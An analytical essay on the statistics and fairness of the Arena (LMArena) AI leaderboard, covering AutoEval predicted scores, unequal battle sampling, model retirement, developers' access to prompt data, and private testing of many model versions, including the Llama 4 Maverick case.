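Four image models are too few to show a general pattern, but Arena released data that would allow a proper study on April 2, 2026: the entire history of its leaderboards, covering 10 arenas and hundreds of models. Nobody appears to have published how far first scores usually drift. A study would need to check whether new models' scores tend to fall, as they would if early voters favoured novelty, or rise and fall about equally, as they would if luck were the main cause. It would also need to account for changes that affect every score at once.

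### Scores before anyone has voted

On July 30, 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which can score a new model before any person has voted on it. According to *AutoEval scores* (Arena, 2026), the system can rank a model in under an hour instead of days. Arena labels these scores "AutoEval" and updates them once it has enough human votes.

The predictions come from a reward model, an AI system trained on millions of Arena votes to grade answers by how much people will like them. To score a new model, Arena has it answer a real prompt that another model has already answered. The reward model grades both answers, and Arena converts the difference between the grades into a predicted vote, using the same formula that the Bradley-Terry model applies to strengths. If the new model's answer gets a grade of 1.5 and the other answer gets 1.0, the new model receives 62% of a vote and its opponent 38%.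 Arena combines these fractional votes with real human votes on the other models and calculates the scores as usual.

To test the system, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and predicted the scores of models released afterwards. The predicted ranking closely matched the ranking from human votes, with a rank correlation above 0.98, and most predicted scores fell well within the human scores' confidence intervals. In comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when they were more than 10 points apart, and every time when the gap was more than 15 points.

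Those results are good, and in some cases AutoEval may be more accurate than a model's first thousand human votes. If one model was exactly 10 points better than another and each had 1,000 votes, people would rank the better one first only 74% of the time. That isn't directly comparable with Arena's 90%, which also covers pairs that are much further apart and easier to order. The high correlation is similarly limited because it covers both strong and weak models. Neither the 90% nor the correlation is much evidence of how well AutoEval can order two leading models a few points apart, which Arena considers too close to separate even with human votes.

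AutoEval also makes a different kind of error from a small sample of voters. Arena can generate as many predicted votes as it likes, so sampling error need not be a serious problem. But if the reward model underrates a certain style of answer, it will do so every time, and more predictions won't help. The risk is probably greatest for a model that does something people have rarely seen, because past votes contain few examples of how they react to it. Arena acknowledges that preferences change over time and says that training has to combine the long record of old votes with more recent ones.

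Votes on older models therefore help determine a new model's first score. If people's tastes have changed since those votes, that predicted score will reflect their old tastes until new votes replace it.

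## Does a leading model gain more votes, data and users?

A high rank on Arena could help a developer's next model rank highly too. Arena shows leading models more often, and each battle sends the developer a prompt it can use to train that next model. If the training raised the next model's rank, this would be cumulative advantage, even if the ranking influenced no one's vote.

The evidence is stronger for the early steps than for the later ones. Under Arena's published rules, leading models can get extra battles and developers receive conversation data. One experiment suggests that training on such data helps, although an AI judge cast the votes. The claim that extra data gives the next model a higher rank is an inference.

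### How often do leading models appear?

Singh and colleagues examined 243 public models from 42 developers, using data from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. To estimate sampling rates, they collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. For each developer, they reported the highest share of a day's battles that any of its models reached: 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company.

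The researchers counted about 38 public models still active that spring. Each battle compares two models, so if all had been equally likely to be chosen, each would have appeared in 2/38 of battles, or 5.3%. The most frequently chosen models appeared at more than six times that rate.

These figures are daily peaks from a small sample. Spread evenly over three months, 5,800 battles come to about 65 a day, and a model with a true rate of 20% would exceed 30% on two or three days by chance. A company with many models also has more chances to record an unusually busy day. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole tenfold gap between Google and Reka, but the gap on a typical day may have been smaller.

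LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* repeats that the company shows the best models more often for visitors' benefit, whoever made them, and adds that the biggest labs often have several of these models. The peak rates don't compare equally ranked models from different developers, so they can't show whether a model's rank or its maker mattered more. New releases may also have raised the peaks, because Arena gives new models extra battles, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3 both reached the top of the table on March 4, 2025.

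Chiang and colleagues had described a different rule in 2024, which favours the pairs whose results are least certain:

chance of drawing a pair ∝ √(v / n) − √(v / (n + 1))

Here *n* is the number of votes on the pair so far and *v* measures how much those votes vary. The expression shows how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty. If two pairs have the same *v*, a pair with 100 votes comes up about 31 times as often as a pair with 1,000. Under this rule, a model gets extra battles because its strength is uncertain, not because it leads. Singh and colleagues urged Arena to adopt the rule and found no evidence that it was in use.

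In the policy it published on April 30, 2026, Arena still gives new and leading models extra battles but does not state how many. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must include two, so unreleased models could appear in up to 80% of battles and fill up to 40% of all model slots. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 audit under these rules.

### What does reweighting correct?

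Arena's claim that unequal sampling leaves its scores unbiased rests on the weight it gives each vote. In the method that Chiang and colleagues describe, that weight is:

weight of a vote = 1 / probability of drawing that pair

If Arena draws one pair ten times as often as another, each vote on the first pair counts a tenth as much, so the two pairs have equal influence overall. The scores are "unbiased" in the sense that they estimate the result of a tournament in which every pair meets equally often.

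The three models from the opening section show the effect. A beat B in 60% of their battles, B beat C in 75%, and A beat C in 60%. Suppose Arena now draws A against B ten times as often, and the percentages stay the same:

| Battles and method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 battles for each pair | 1,012 | 1,000 | 879 |
| 1,000 battles between A and B, no reweighting | 1,062 | 1,000 | 903 |
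| 1,000 battles between A and B, with reweighting | 1,012 | 1,000 | 879 |

Without reweighting, A's lead over B grows from 12 points to 62, because the 1,000 battles against B outweigh A's worse-than-expected result against C. Reweighting restores the original scores. It matters here because no three scores fit all three results. If voters followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the mix of opponents would not change the scores on average.

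Reweighting reduces precision. A now has 1,100 votes, but each of the 100 votes against C counts ten times as much as a vote against B, so the 1,100 votes carry about as much information as 364 equally weighted votes.

Reweighting also cannot supply votes that a rarely shown model never received. Out of 30,000 battles, a model with a sampling rate of 34% would appear in 10,200 and one with a rate of 3.3% in 990. Against opponents of similar strength, the margin of error would be about 7 points for the first model and 22 for the second. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the open-source version of the ranking code, contains a real example from data released in July 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a margin of about 6.5 points, while an earlier preview had a margin of 16.

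Developers also still receive unequal amounts of data, because Arena applies the weights after people have voted. By then, the developer of the model in 10,200 battles has already received ten times as many prompts. And if two models never meet, there are no votes between them to reweight.

### What happens when Arena retires a model?

A low score can cause a model to stop receiving votes. Under the rules at the time of the audit, Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three providers offered models with higher Arena scores for the same price or less. Singh and colleagues objected that "and/or" left it unclear whether one condition was enough.

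The 2026 policy lets Arena retire a model that the public can no longer use, that has a newer version, or that several developers have beaten on both score and price. It sets no minimum number of votes.

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing by March and April 2025, while Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. They describe all 205 as silently retired, but at least nine must have been on the official list, since 205 and 47 add up to nine more than 243. About 80% of proprietary models had almost stopped appearing, compared with nearly 90% of models that anyone can download. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly, and according to its current policy, a public list records every model it has removed from battles.

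In August 2025, Arena explained that battles against retired models still count towards the scores of the models that remain. However, those results can go out of date.

Singh and colleagues simulated the effect of retiring a model from a ranking, using four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% of the time on the other. The first 1,000 battles mostly used tasks that suited B, and the next 1,000 mostly used tasks that suited D. Retiring D halfway through changed the final order of the models.

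In a simplified version, where the tasks switch completely at the halfway point and B and D meet equally often in each half, B would win 55% of their battles overall if both stayed to the end. If D is retired at the halfway point, B's record against it stays at 90%, and B's rating still benefits from those wins. Reweighting can't correct this, because the weights depend on how often a pair met, not when.

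The share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. But Chen and colleagues found that preferences between unchanged models held steady in 2024, which suggests that old results usually remained a fair guide over those months. Their finding is an average over many pairs of models, so a model that was unusually good at Russian, for example, could still have deserved a higher score as Russian prompts became more common.

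Retiring models can also weaken the direct and indirect comparisons that put all models on one scale. The Bradley-Terry calculation gives a single finite answer only if, however the models are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. If the new models had won every battle against the old ones, a wider gap between the two groups' ratings would always fit the votes better, so the calculation would never reach a final answer.

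In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, seven models played 2,000 battles. The scores ranked all seven correctly when any two models could be paired, but misplaced four when each model faced only a few of the others. This shows that sparse links between models can cause errors, but not that they have done so on Arena. A new model on Arena normally faces many established ones before those are retired, so chains of battles connect one year's models to the next.

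Errors build up along such a chain. If nine links each had an independent margin of 7 points and no other chain connected the two ends, the difference between the ends would have a margin of 21 points. The real error is smaller because many parallel chains connect the models. It affects comparisons between old and new models most, since voters can compare the current leaders directly.

### Who receives the prompts?

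Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of Arena's data from how often its models appeared. Google's share was 19.2% and OpenAI's 20.4%. The next table also divides each group's share by its number of models. The number of proprietary models is the total of 243 minus the models in the other two groups.

| Type of model | Share of data | Models | Average share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
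| Proprietary | 61.4% | 119 | 0.52% |
| Open-weight (free to download) | 29.7% | 83 | 0.36% |
| Fully open-source | 8.9% | 41 | 0.22% |

LMArena objected that the researchers had put open models' share at 8.8%, when its own statistics showed 40.9%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models raises it to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. The two sides therefore roughly agree that about half of the models received about 40% of the data.

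The largest developers may have received more prompts than their shares suggest. Each battle sends the same prompt to two models, but the shares add up to 100%, so each share is a fraction of all model appearances. If Arena paired models at random, a company with 20.4% of the appearances would receive about 37% of the prompts.

A developer that hosts its own model can collect all the prompts Arena sends to it. Singh and colleagues explain that if another company hosts the model, the developer has to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data from its model's battles.

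That 20% includes votes, so developers can see which answers visitors preferred, which they cannot learn from the prompts sent to their models. LMSYS (2024) also offered developers of unreleased models their rating and up to 20% of the votes in its March policy. Under its current policy, Arena promises them conversation data to help improve their models, but gives no percentage. Developers receive more data when they test several unreleased versions. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three.

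Developers can also get feedback without a high rank. Arena publishes some of its data, and since September 2025 it has sold an evaluation service, described in LMArena's *AI Evaluations*, that includes representative samples of users' feedback. The journalists Roof and Drew name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers for its evaluations. Paid access weakens the link between rank and data, but it favours developers who can afford it.

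### Does training on Arena data raise a model's rank?

Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult English prompts taken from Arena, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also gave each copy MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

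| Training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled. Converted to Arena's scale, that is a rise from 205 points behind Llama to about level with it. Roughly three-quarters of the gain came from the increase from 0% to 30%. Singh and colleagues consider this estimate conservative because they did not tune the training and large developers may have far more data.

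LMArena replied that the experiment is not reliable evidence about Arena itself, because ArenaHard never changes and no person voted. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation describes models in general. GPT-4o might rate a model trained on Arena data higher than people would, and then the ArenaHard result would exaggerate the model's gain on Arena. The NeurIPS version of Singh and colleagues' paper still includes the 112% relative gain, and its abstract presents the figure as a result on ArenaHard.

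The flat MMLU scores are weaker evidence of overfitting than they may seem. MMLU scores multiple-choice answers, while Arena's voters judge whole responses to their own questions, so training could make a model more helpful in conversation without teaching it new facts. Testing the model with prompts and votes from other people, collected outside Arena, would better show whether the improvement carries over.

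Recent prompts could be especially useful because some recur. Cohere received 197,217 single-turn conversations from Arena between November 2024 and April 2025, and on average 20% of each month's conversations were duplicates or near-duplicates. About 7.3% of December's prompts reappeared word for word in January, or 9% counting close matches. A developer could learn from recent prompts which subjects and languages were becoming more common, but it could not simply memorise next month's questions, because most were new.

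No one yet knows whether such data have raised any developer's rank. Singh and colleagues show that developers with more battles tend to have higher-scoring models, but those developers also have more computing power, more staff and, in some cases, popular chatbots that supply additional prompts. LMArena says that developers who test on the site learn from its users' feedback, but it doesn't say how much this improves their later models.

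Even if a leading model does gain more votes, data and users, its lead need not keep growing. Suppose a lucky 20-point lead brings enough extra data to make the developer's next model 5 points better. At the same rate, those 5 points would add 1.25 points to the model after that, and the effect of the original luck would soon be negligible. The advantage would last only if each point of lead added at least one point to the next model. Nobody seems to have estimated how much a point of lead actually adds.

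### Does popularity build on itself on Hugging Face?

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models. It shows each model's downloads over the past 30 days and its total likes. Visitors can sort models by either number, which makes popular models easier to find, like the songs at the top of the Music Lab's ordered list.

A small minority of models attracts nearly all the attention. For *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected data on almost 2.7 million models in February 2026. Of the 967,002 that were at least six months old and not very small, only 6.9% had two or more likes. Within that group, the rank correlation between likes and downloads was 0.36, so a model's rank by likes is a poor guide to its rank by downloads. One reason is that software can download a model automatically, without anyone deciding they like it.

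*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed weekly model downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Over 265 weeks, only 2,875 different models filled the 53,000 places in the weekly top 200, so a model that made the list spent 18 weeks on it on average. These models made up about 0.3% of the 851,000 models in the main dataset but accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

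A model can stay at the top for a long time without people continuing to choose it, because software can download it automatically. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models. Whenever its developers test their code, vLLM automatically downloads OPT-125M, an old Meta model. To reduce such effects, the researchers counted at most one download per user per day, and in much of their analysis they ignored downloads of models more than a year old.

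Google, Meta and OpenAI lost download share despite any advantage from their early popularity. Before late 2022, the three together had between 40% and 60% of downloads. Their share later fell sharply, while the share of developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20% to more than half. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had 9.6% of downloads, and its DeepSeek-R1 was the most downloaded model. That count leaves out older models, which removes part of an early leader's advantage, but Google and Meta could still have stayed ahead with new releases.

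The applications that people build on the site show a similar imbalance. *The AI Community Building the Future* (2024) found that at least half of the models in use appeared in only one application, while three appeared in 1,000 or more. One of the three was GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that newer models had long surpassed in ability. People may have kept using it because of habit and old tutorials, but a small, free and familiar model can also be the sensible choice for a simple demonstration.

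None of these studies separates cumulative advantage from quality. Wu and colleagues found that popular models had longer descriptions and more code examples. Given one popular and one unpopular model chosen at random, their best classifier would rate the popular one higher about 86% of the time when downloads defined popularity. But good documentation may attract users, having many users may give developers a reason to write it, or capable developers may produce both good models and good documentation.

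*Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) borrows a formula from research on how scientific papers gain citations. It predicts how many new models people will make by adapting an existing one:

adaptations by time t = m × (e^(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1)

The number μ sets how soon adoption peaks, σ sets how slowly interest fades, and *m* sets the overall scale. Φ rises from 0 to 1 as time passes. The remaining number, λ, is the model's "relative fitness", and raising it from 2 to 3 triples the eventual total. The original citation formula assumes cumulative advantage, meaning that papers with more citations attract further citations faster.

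Researchers estimate a model's fitness, λ, from the growth they are trying to explain, so a good model and a mediocre one with a lucky start can get the same λ. The forecasts can also be badly wrong. From 20 days of data, the paper predicted 1.3 billion downloads of DeepSeek-R1 within 75 days. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads for all 851,000 models over five years, although they excluded repeated downloads.

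To separate luck from quality, researchers would need to raise download counts at random, as Hanson and Putler did, but no one appears to have published such an experiment with AI models on Hugging Face.

### Does a higher rank bring users or money?

Developers evidently think rank matters. Constantin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena's rankings when they launch models. These citations make the rankings more visible to customers, but don't show how many customers act on them.

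In Klesel and Messer's experiment, nearly everyone who saw only performance ratings preferred a five-star chatbot to an identical three-star one, which suggests that a leading model might gain users. But real customers also consider price, speed and their own experience, and the leading models on Arena differ by much less than two stars. A developer therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how many users it would gain by moving from second place to first.

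Comparing the downloads of high-ranked and low-ranked models wouldn't answer that question either, because better models should attract more users even if nobody looks at the leaderboard. It would be fairer to compare models that are almost equally strong. Luck largely decides which of them Arena lists first, so a consistent difference in their later downloads could be an effect of rank. Arena and Longpre and colleagues have released the histories such a study would need, at least for downloadable models, but nobody appears to have done one.

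The effect on investment is even less certain. A developer with a leading model may find it easier to raise money, but investors can also see its revenue, staff and technology. Investment can pay for a better model, so it may be a cause of a high rank as well as a result of one.

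## Can a developer raise its score by testing many versions?

Developers can test unreleased models on Arena under code names and see the scores privately, which can raise the score they later publish. If a developer tests ten versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score, that version may have had lucky votes, or voters may prefer it to the other nine, or both. Further voting corrects for luck, but the score will still reflect the voters' preference, whether or not that version is more useful to anyone else.

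### The Llama 4 case

In early April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmed Al-Dahle, advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, in a post that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Singh and colleagues note that Meta's model entered Arena's ranking in second place.

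The version that people could download was different from the one Arena's voters had judged, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta had tuned for conversation. After users raised questions, Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles on April 8. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also said Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers, and promised to update its rules.

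Arena then added the downloadable version to the site. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version ranked 32nd by April 12, though score differences between models are often marginal.

Voters apparently liked the experimental version's answers, and nobody had cast false votes for it. But the score was for a version that people couldn't get, and anyone who downloaded Maverick because it ranked second received a model that Arena's voters liked much less.

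### How many versions did developers test?

Singh and colleagues asked Arena's unnamed models to identify themselves and found 27 unreleased Meta models in the main text battles between January and March 2025. Another 16 appeared only in battles about images, bringing Meta's total to 43. In the text battles, the researchers also found ten unreleased models from Google, seven from Amazon, and one each from xAI and Reka.

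These counts depend on models identifying their makers correctly, which they don't always do. Experimental models from Arena's own team, for example, identified themselves as ChatGPT. The researchers had at least eight replies pointing to Meta for each of 20 of its 27 models, but between one and four for each of the other seven, which had code names from unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7. Meta was also about to launch Llama 4 during those three months, so a developer with a launch at another time of year may have tested more versions than its count suggests.

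The count shows that Meta had many versions to choose from, but not how they scored or how Meta chose among them. Singh and colleagues also point to circumstantial evidence about Google. A Gemini model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model overtook it on November 20, and a new Gemini model took the lead a day later. Google is unlikely to have developed the second model in a week, so it was probably testing several at once.

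Arena had partly disclosed the practice that Singh and colleagues call "undisclosed". Its public policy, which Willison (2024) quoted a year earlier, stated that developers could test unreleased models anonymously. But the quoted passage did not mention testing many versions of the same model. In its reply to the critics, LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test many versions.

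The two sides also disagree about who had access to private testing. Singh and colleagues saw no private tests by academic labs and concluded that only certain developers knew about the option. LMArena answered that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. It had helped Cohere, where several of the critics work, to test nine models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. These tests show that a developer who asked could get access, but Cohere began private testing only after its researchers learned about the practice in discussions with LMArena's team, so other developers may not have known to ask.

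### How lucky is the best of fifty?

Suppose a developer submits several identical copies of one model under different code names. Each copy receives its own votes, so the scores will differ by chance. Any one copy is as likely to score too low as too high. The best of ten scores too low only if all ten do, which happens about one time in a thousand.

The average size of this advantage depends on the number of copies, *N*, and the number of votes for each, *n*:

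average luck of the best copy = c × 347.4 / √n

The second part is the usual chance variation in a score, which has a standard deviation of 6.3 points with 3,000 votes. The number *c* is how many standard deviations the highest of *N* random draws from a normal distribution lies above the average. It is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

| Identical copies tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
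|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few copies. If each copy gets 3,000 votes, going from one copy to ten adds about 10 points, and going from ten to 50 adds another 4 or 5.

LMArena ran its own simulation from real Arena data and found a gain of about 11 points for 50 copies with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points for the same case because they approximate *c* as √(2 ln N), which is accurate only for extremely large numbers of copies. For 50 copies it gives 2.80 instead of 2.25.

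*Feedback on Figure 7*, the Arena team's technical note responding to the critics' simulation, calls the effect negligible. Whether that is fair depends on how close the models' scores are. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena's top-ranked model had a 58% chance of beating the 20th-ranked model. That is a lead of 56 points, or about three points per place, so gaining 14 points by luck could move a model up four or five places.

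Luck also matters a lot in a close race. Suppose a rival submits one model that is exactly as good as the developer's 50 copies, and each gets 3,000 votes. All 51 are equally likely to score highest, so the rival comes first only once in 51 times. If the rival's model were 10 points better, a single copy from the developer would still rank above it 13% of the time, and the best of ten copies would do so about 48% of the time.

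This kind of luck can't plausibly explain the Llama 4 case. The best of 27 identical versions would score about 13 points too high after 3,000 votes, while the two Maverick versions ranked 30 places apart. Most of that difference must have come from how they answered.

### What do fresh votes correct?

Luck helped to select the winning version, but it has no influence on votes cast afterwards. If Arena keeps the votes from the private test and adds new ones, the average amount of luck left in the score is

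luck at selection × test votes / (test votes + fresh votes)

The best of 50 copies with 3,000 test votes each starts with a 14-point error, which falls to 7 points after 3,000 fresh votes and to 1.4 after 27,000. LMArena is therefore right that the error disappears in the long run. But a new model gets the most attention in its first weeks, when the error is largest, and a developer who keeps testing and releasing new versions can get a lucky start each time.

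In 2025, LMArena planned to mark a model's score as "provisional" if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label would stay until the model had received 2,000 new votes. At the time, LMArena announced the scores of privately tested models after 2,000 votes in total. If a developer tested 50 copies of the same model, the highest-scoring copy would start about 17 points too high and still be about 9 points too high when LMArena removed the label.

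Arena now uses a "preliminary" label, which applies even if the developer tested only one version. In its April 2026 policy, Arena doesn't specify how many fresh votes a model needs before Arena removes the label, or whether the test votes still count afterwards.

Discarding the test votes at that point would remove the luck completely but make the score less precise. A model with 2,000 test votes and 2,000 fresh ones would have a margin of error of about 15 points instead of 11. Keeping the test votes makes the score slightly too high on average, and readers can't tell by how much without knowing how many versions the developer tested.

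### What if the versions really differ?

Developers rarely have a reason to test identical copies. Near the end of a model's development, they usually have several candidates trained on somewhat different data or with different settings. One may be better at code and another at conversation, and some will appeal to Arena's voters more than others.

To include these differences, Singh and colleagues combine two sources of variation:

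total spread = √(real spread² + chance spread²)

Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each version gets 3,000 votes, so chance adds a standard deviation of 6.3. The total is 21 points. The best of 50 versions would then score about 47 points above the average version. (Singh and colleagues' approximation gives about 56.)

Only about 4 of those 47 points are luck. The other 43 reflect a real difference, because the top-scoring version in such a varied group is usually one that voters do prefer. Luck adds less here than the 14 points it adds with identical copies, because chance has less effect on which version wins. Scoring the winner again on new votes would remove only the 4 points.

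Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as bias and stress that it remains however many people vote. Arena's team objects in *Feedback on Figure 7* that this confuses luck with choosing a better model, and argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Arena is right about the arithmetic. If a version is 43 points more popular with voters, a score that includes those 43 points accurately measures its popularity.

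Whether the gain is harmless depends on why voters prefer the winning version. Suppose half of the variation between versions comes from how useful their answers are, and half from a style that appeals to Arena's voters but doesn't help users. Choosing the winner would add, on average, about 21 points for usefulness and 21 for style. A developer who tested only one version would get neither gain, and could rank below a competitor whose models were no more useful on average.

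The comparison with a single random version probably exaggerates what private testing on Arena adds, though, because a developer without access to Arena would use its own tests and paid raters to choose among its 50 versions. If these favoured the same versions as Arena's voters, private testing on Arena would change little. It matters most when the two disagree, which is also when a high Arena score is least reliable as a guide to general quality.

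LMArena also defended private testing on these grounds. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, its team called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models adapt to the preferences of millions of people. The article also reports the doubts of Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla engineer. A Gemini model that ranked first by a wide margin had not impressed him in his own use, while Claude 3.5, which he considered one of the best, ranked much lower. One experienced user's impressions can't settle whether developers were selecting partly for style, but one would expect this kind of disagreement if they were.

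Nobody outside Arena and the developers can measure how much usefulness and style each contribute to a version's score. Singh and colleagues found that Arena removes private battles from the data it releases, so outsiders can't compare the winning versions with the rejected ones. To separate the two factors, researchers would need access to those versions and a second group of people to judge them on their own tasks.

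### Where did the 100 points come from?

The most widely reported figure in the dispute, a gain of 100 points, comes from a computer simulation. The Decoder wrongly attributes it to controlled experiments with ten nearly identical versions. Nearly identical versions would not produce that gain.

In the revised version of their paper, Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in a summary, but at about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text and an appendix. Testing more versions can't produce a smaller gain in the same simulation, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from different assumptions. *Feedback on Figure 7* responds to an earlier claim of 100 points for 20 versions.

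Dividing each gain by *c* gives the spread that it requires:

| Simulated gain | Standard deviation required | Average gap between two random versions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 points from 20 versions | About 27 points | About 30 points |
| 100 points from 20 versions | About 54 points | About 60 points |
| 100 points from 10 versions | About 65 points | About 73 points |

By this calculation, the 100-point gain from ten versions requires two random candidates for the same release to differ by more than 56 points, which was the gap between first and 20th place on Arena in early 2026. That is possible if a developer tests very different models, but it isn't a reasonable assumption for final candidates the developer considers about equally good.

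LMArena objected that the size of the gain depended entirely on the spread of scores the researchers had chosen, and that they had drawn those scores from a normal distribution without simulating any votes. In the revised paper, Singh and colleagues describe generating battles and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to them. This addresses the second objection but not the first, because the gain still depends on how much the versions differ, and nobody has published the real spread.

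The abstract of the paper's NeurIPS version mentions the 27 private versions but gives no figure for the simulated gain. The 50-point figure is the better supported of the two in the revised paper, because the appendix repeats it and it depends on a more plausible spread. It is still an illustration of what could happen, not an estimate of any developer's actual gain.

### Two tests on the live site

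Singh and colleagues also submitted two pairs of Cohere's own models to Arena in March 2025. One pair was two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model that can interpret images, and the other was two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both strong candidates for release according to Cohere's internal tests. The last column gives the approximate 95% margin of error for the difference between the two scores, calculated from the margin of each.

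| Pair | Scores | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1069 and 1052 | 17 points | ±30 points |
| Different versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1097 and 1059 | 38 points | ±34 points |

Four other models ranked between the identical copies. Their 17-point difference is well within chance, and two identical models with margins this wide would differ by at least as much about a quarter of the time. LMArena made the same point in its reply and criticised the researchers for leaving out the confidence intervals, which the revised paper includes. (LMArena gave the lower score as 1054.)

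LMArena took the overlapping intervals as evidence that nothing was wrong, while Singh and colleagues took the difference in scores as evidence that a developer could benefit from submitting a model twice. Both are right, because a developer can benefit from publishing the higher score even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Choosing 1069 over 1052 would have put the published score 8.5 points above the average of the two. The usual gain from submitting two copies with such margins is about 6 points.

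The margins correspond to only about 1,000 votes per copy. With 3,000 votes, as in LMArena's calculation, the average gain from a second copy would be less than 4 points.

Nine models ranked between the two different versions, which scored 38 points apart. This gap is slightly larger than its margin of error, so it would normally count as evidence of a real difference, though the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 72 points. But Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the "extreme ends" of what they obtained. If they picked the most striking result, the true difference is probably smaller than 38 points, and the evidence for it is weaker than the margin of error suggests.

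A single pair also can't show how much a developer's versions usually differ. The result fits a spread of about 27 points, as in the 50-point simulation, but it also fits a much smaller one.

### Copies that everyone can see

Hays and colleagues study how a developer could openly exploit luck by publishing several copies, or near-copies, of the same model and hoping that one ranks highly. The near-copies might come from different stages of the same training run. Unlike in private testing, all the copies stay in the table, but the developer benefits if people look only at its best result.

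The researchers compare each copy to a lottery ticket. If two developers each enter one equally good model, each has an even chance of coming first. If one of them enters a second copy, its chance rises to two in three. The researchers prove that copying can help a developer even when every voter is honest and the Bradley-Terry model describes the votes perfectly. The benefit exists only because the number of votes is limited, and it would disappear with infinitely many votes.

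Each copy also becomes a new opponent for the other models, which can raise or lower their scores. Hays and colleagues show that this has little effect on a model's chance of winning when each pair of models has many battles.

One proposed remedy would require developers to rank their own models before Arena publishes the scores. If the votes match the developer's order, the scores stand. Otherwise, all the models involved get the lowest score among them.

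The two Aya-Vision-8B scores illustrate why this works. Suppose a developer ranks copy X above copy Y. If X scores 1069 and Y scores 1052, the scores match the developer's ranking and X keeps 1069. If X scores 1052 and Y scores 1069, the scores contradict the ranking and both copies get 1052. In either case, X gets the score it would have had alone and Y never finishes above it, so submitting a second copy doesn't give the developer another chance at a higher score.

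The rule would also make the table more accurate if developers know which of their models are better. But it applies only to models they enter in the ranking, so a developer who privately tested ten versions and withdrew nine would have only one left to rank.

Adding copies of another company's model can also help. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models to simulate adding ten copies of a model that loses to the promoted model but does well against that model's competitors. This usually raised the promoted model by one to seven places, and by 15 in the most extreme case. However, Arena would have to accept all ten copies, so this would be harder in practice than testing one's own versions.

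### What has Arena changed?

Arena's April 2026 policy addresses the mismatch in the Llama 4 case. A developer can now get a score for a model before releasing it if it publicly commits to a release within two weeks and confirms in writing that the released model will be identical to the one on Arena. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the model from the ranking until it can be retested. The model must also remain available to Arena for at least 30 days.

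If this rule had applied in 2025, Meta would have had to either release the experimental Maverick or give a false confirmation to use the early-access route for it. Arena doesn't explain how it would detect a difference between the tested and released versions, and only its early-access rules require written confirmation. For models that developers test anonymously and release later, Arena relies on the preliminary label and fresh votes.

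The policy leaves the choice among many versions largely untouched. Singh and colleagues had made five demands in 2025, and Arena has adopted only one of them:

| Demand | Arena's policy in April 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested, with no withdrawals | Developers receive the results in private and can withdraw unreleased models | No |
| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Every developer may test several versions, within the site's capacity | No |
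| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena has no shares for each type of model | No |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have equal chances, with extra battles for new and leading ones | No |
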